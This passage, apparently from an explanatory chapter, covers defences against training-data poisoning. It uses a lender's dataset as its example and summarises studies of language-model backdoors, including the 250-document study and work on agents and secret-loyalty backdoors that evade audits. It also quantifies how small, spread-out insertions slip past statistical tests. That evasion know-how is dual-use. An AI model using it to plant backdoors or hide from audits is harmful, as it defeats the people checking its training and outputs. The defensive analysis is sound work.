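The direction of the false labels suggests intent, since spammers gain when the filter accepts spam. The attempts were also sudden and large, consistent with the agencies' rule. However, large attacks are the easiest to notice, so a list of discovered attacks is weak evidence of how many slow ones there were. Bursztein gives no figures for how far the attempts moved the filter.

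Bursztein recommends three defences. The first is to limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses, either with a cap or by giving less weight to each additional report they send. The second is to run the new model alongside the old one on the same traffic and measure how many decisions change. The third is to require the new model to classify a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages correctly before release.

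The lender can enforce a cap without recognising false rows. If each broker can contribute at most ten rows to a batch, someone who wants to insert 250 needs at least 25 broker accounts. But Bursztein notes that restrictions on each account have encouraged a black market in accounts and internet addresses, so the lender also has to verify who its brokers are.

### How few rows can escape a test

Suppose a fraction e of the batch consists of false rows. If F is the cumulative distribution of income in the genuine rows and H is the one in the false rows, the batch has the distribution

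G(x) = (1 − e)F(x) + eH(x).

Subtracting F(x) gives

|G(x) − F(x)| = e × |H(x) − F(x)| ≤ e,

because two cumulative distributions can never differ by more than 1. The false rows therefore move D by at most e, whatever values they contain. With 100 false rows in a batch of 10,000, e is 0.01, while the 5% threshold is 0.019. If all 100 false incomes equal the median, the largest difference between H and F is only 0.5, and the false rows contribute at most 0.005.

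If the false rows always make up 1% of the batch, the threshold falls to 0.01 when

1.358 × √(2/n) = 0.01, so n = 2 × (1.358/0.01)² ≈ 37,000 rows on each side.

But an attacker has no reason to insert more rows just because the batch has grown. For k false rows among n, the shift can reach the threshold only if k/n is at least 1.92/√n, which means that k must be at least 1.92 × √n. The table gives the result for two sets of equal size:

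| Rows on each side | False rows needed to reach the threshold | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 192 | 1.9% |
| 37,000 | 370 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,920 | 0.19% |

These figures are the best case for the lender because they assume that every false value lies beyond all the genuine ones. Chance differences can push D over the threshold with fewer false rows, but the lender can't rely on that. As the data grow, the test detects a smaller share of false rows, but that share amounts to more rows.

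Joint tests have the same limit, because making a fraction e of the rows false cannot change the share of any combination of values by more than e. If 1% of the batch is false, even the best possible classifier can tell old rows from new only 50.5% of the time, which is below the 50.8% threshold for 10,000 held-out rows. MMD² scales with the square of e, so making 1% of the rows false produces at most a ten-thousandth of the value for a completely false batch.

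Testing smaller groups separately can reveal the same false rows. If all 100 false applications came from one branch with 200 rows, half of that branch's data would be false. When comparing those rows with 200 earlier ones, D could reach 0.50, well above the threshold of 0.136. An attacker who spread the false applications evenly over all 50 branches would add only two to each, but would need a way to enter data at every branch.

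### Counting rare values

A small number of rows can still stand out if they share a value that is normally rare. Suppose an employer that usually appears about 10 times in a million applications appears 260 times. The extra 250 rows change the employer's share by 0.025 percentage points, far below the 0.19 points that the KS test would need. But a count that averages 10 has a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2, so 260 is 79 standard deviations above the average. If the same 250 rows were spread over common employers, no single count would look unusual.

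The lender would notice the excess only if it counted how often that employer appears. Counting many values reduces the test's power surprisingly little. If the lender tracks a million values, each expected 10 times, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05 divided by a million, and a count of 32 is enough to raise an alarm.

Combinations of values are harder to monitor than single values. Fifty branches, two employment statuses, ten age bands and 10,000 employers form ten million groups, most of them empty in any batch. The number of possible phrases in text is even larger. The lender can count single values and the combinations its model treats separately, but it can't count every pattern someone might use to tamper with the data.

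### The 250-document study

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read, so it matters how many false documents it takes to change them. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured this number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and gave larger models proportionally more text, measured in tokens.

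The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger made the model produce gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents, not their share of the training data, predicted success. The same held when the researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples), where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

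A test on distributions would have almost no chance of detecting so few documents. If all documents were as long as the average poisoned one, 1,680 tokens, the largest model's 260 billion tokens would make about 155 million documents. By the formula above, a KS test on any one property of the documents would need about 24,000 poisoned ones to reach its threshold, almost a hundred times as many as the attack used.

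Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours they triggered as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training developers normally do before releasing a model, though continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. They call for more work on defences and for tests of more complex behaviour.

Later studies show that the answer depends on the attacker's aim. *SilentCall* (September 2026) examined agents, which are models that can operate software tools. It also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their share, but the more complex behaviour required several times as many. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that both number and share matter in fine-tuning, and that a large amount of clean data weakens the effect of a few poisoned examples.

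Broad damage, by contrast, grows with the share of the data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a controlled share of corrupted tokens and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately proportional to a power of the corrupted share. They prove that under ordinary smoothness conditions the power is 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured power was not a whole number, which they attribute to rare examples that carry much of the information. An attacker who wants to damage a model broadly therefore has to corrupt a substantial share of its data, which tests on distributions are more likely to detect than a small, targeted insertion.

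The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. That may weaken some attacks, but Souly and colleagues found that twenty times as much clean data did not prevent theirs.

The lender's model is much simpler than a language model, so 250 is not a threshold for its table. Suppose someone adds 100 false applications from people without a job, all showing repaid loans. The reference has 2,000 applicants without a job, of whom 400 defaulted, so the false rows lower the default rate only from 20% to 400/2,100, or 19%. But if all 100 belong to a group with only 10 genuine applicants, two of whom defaulted, that group's rate falls from 20% to 2/110, or 1.8%. A model flexible enough to treat the group separately would predict a very low default rate for it. However, because the group was so small, its growth from 10 to 110 rows is easy to detect by counting.

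### Screening individual rows

Row-level screening looks for individual false rows, so it can work when they are too few to change a distribution noticeably. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, show that it can work very well on images. Their method starts with a few examples an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. A neural network trained on a separate image collection computes an embedding of each image. The method then compares each unverified image with the verified ones and gives the most similar examples the most weight in a vote on whether it is poisoned.

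For example, suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poisoned example and 0.6 to one verified clean example. Each example's vote is weighted by exp(τ × similarity), where a larger τ gives the closest examples a larger share. If τ is 10, the poisoned example gets e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁶), or 95% of the vote.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks that used no trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. If the training set had the standard 50,000 images, at least 48% of the discarded images were poisoned. After this filtering, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Against backdoors, SAGE was the only method tested that suppressed the attacks without discarding too much data. One competitor stopped more attacks, but removed so much data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%.

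SAGE's main weakness is that the lender must already have found some poisoned examples, and looking at the data may not be enough to find them. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned items whose labels were still correct. In the same study, five defences that compare data with a supposedly clean set failed even when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, which is another reason to protect the reference data. The lender can spot poisoned examples more easily than the annotators could if it can compare an application with a payslip obtained directly from the employer.

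How well a screen works can depend heavily on the kind of poison. *RPP* (2026) compares several screens on images. One of them caught 97.8% of one kind of poisoned image and wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean ones, but on another kind it caught 9.3% and wrongly flagged 26.7%. If the first pair of rates applied to a batch of 10,000 rows with 100 poisoned, the screen would flag 98 poisoned and 277 clean rows, which is still a useful list for inspection. At the second pair of rates, it would flag 9 poisoned and about 2,640 clean rows, so poisoned rows would make up a smaller share of the list than of the whole batch.

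Another screen in the same comparison caught 92.1% of the second kind and wrongly flagged 4.3% of clean images, but caught only 52.9% of a third kind. The lender should therefore choose screens that rely on different signals and test them on harmless, simulated faults in its own data.

Checking where data came from can help even when the rows look plausible. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) studied AI agents that searched for data sets online and used them in research. In 49.6% of 450 runs with three agents, a falsified data set led to a false conclusion with no warning from the agent. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs. Telling them to act as careful scientists helped, but 16.7% of runs still ended in a false conclusion.

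The researchers then gave the agents a structured audit, with instructions to look for papers that cite the data, check for signs of use by other people, search for statistical anomalies, compare related data sets and consider the possibility of poisoning. Detection rose to 77%. None of the 150 runs with the audit ended in an unflagged false conclusion, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% if the runs were independent. The best warning signs were disagreement with related data sets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values or a suspiciously uniform distribution. The agents were analysing data rather than training on it, but a lender could apply the same checks to a data set it buys.

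Other studies show that filters miss some tampering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary filters for web text removed most but not all of the injected text, although larger models retained less of its effect after later training. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that word-frequency checks and language-model judges stopped standard poisoning, but that one kind of poisoning survived all 11 defences applied to the data. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), concludes that most defences used during training are still largely ineffective when poisoned samples look statistically normal. For regression, the setting closest to the lender's table, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues,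 2026) found that some poisoned rows pass existing defences and that the paper's own method, BayesClean, does better.

### What each control adds

Because each kind of check depends on different evidence, the lender can use several to cover one another's gaps:

| Control | What it adds | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Shows that a stored file has changed | Data that were false when someone computed the hash |
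| Digital signature | Shows whose key approved a version | A dishonest signer or a stolen key |
| Provenance | Links rows to a source, an account and a processing step | False rows from a trusted source |
| Two-sample tests | Show broad changes in marginals or dependence | A small share of false rows; a reference with the same contamination |
| Counts of rare values | Show small insertions that share a value | Patterns nobody counts |
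| Row-level screening | Selects suspicious rows for inspection | Rows that look normal to the screen |
| Tests of the trained model | Show changes in behaviour, whatever the data look like | Behaviour that no test input triggers |

Hashes are particularly useful for data that stay on other people's servers. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and if a domain on the list expires, its new owner can replace the images. The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever compiles the list publish a hash of each item, and that users discard downloads that don't match. This protects against later replacement, but it can't help with pages that a crawler collects for the first time, because nobody has checked an original version.

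For those pages, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. The lender can similarly compare an applicant's stated income with both a payslip and a bank statement. Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent, since one person may have forged both documents.

Testing the trained model is useful when the training data are unavailable or look normal. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes two defences for models that summarise text. The first searches the training data for samples with an unusual influence on the model. The second needs only the model. It makes small changes to the opening sentences of a text and checks how much the summary worsens, because these changes degrade the summaries of poisoned models much more than those of clean ones.

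*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that monitoring the data set flagged poisoned samples, while audits that could only query the trained model mostly missed the problem. Monitoring the model in use can also catch hidden behaviour. *SilentCall* reports a detector that caught every attack in its evaluation, with a false alarm rate of 1.73%.

The lender can test its own model by running the old and new versions on the same applicants, as Bursztein recommends, and comparing their predictions for small groups as well as on average. For the 10 in every 10,000 applicants whose estimated default rate fell from 20% to 1.8%, the prediction changes by about 18 percentage points, but the average prediction for all applicants changes by only 0.018 points. A golden set without anyone from that group would not reveal the change, so the lender should search older applications for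 the groups whose predictions changed most.

Different people should also own the controls, because an employee who can enter applications, sign the batch and raise the alarm limits could evade most of the controls in the table without help. The lender should keep the signing key away from anyone who can edit the data, and require a second person to approve changes to the reference, the screening rules and the golden set.
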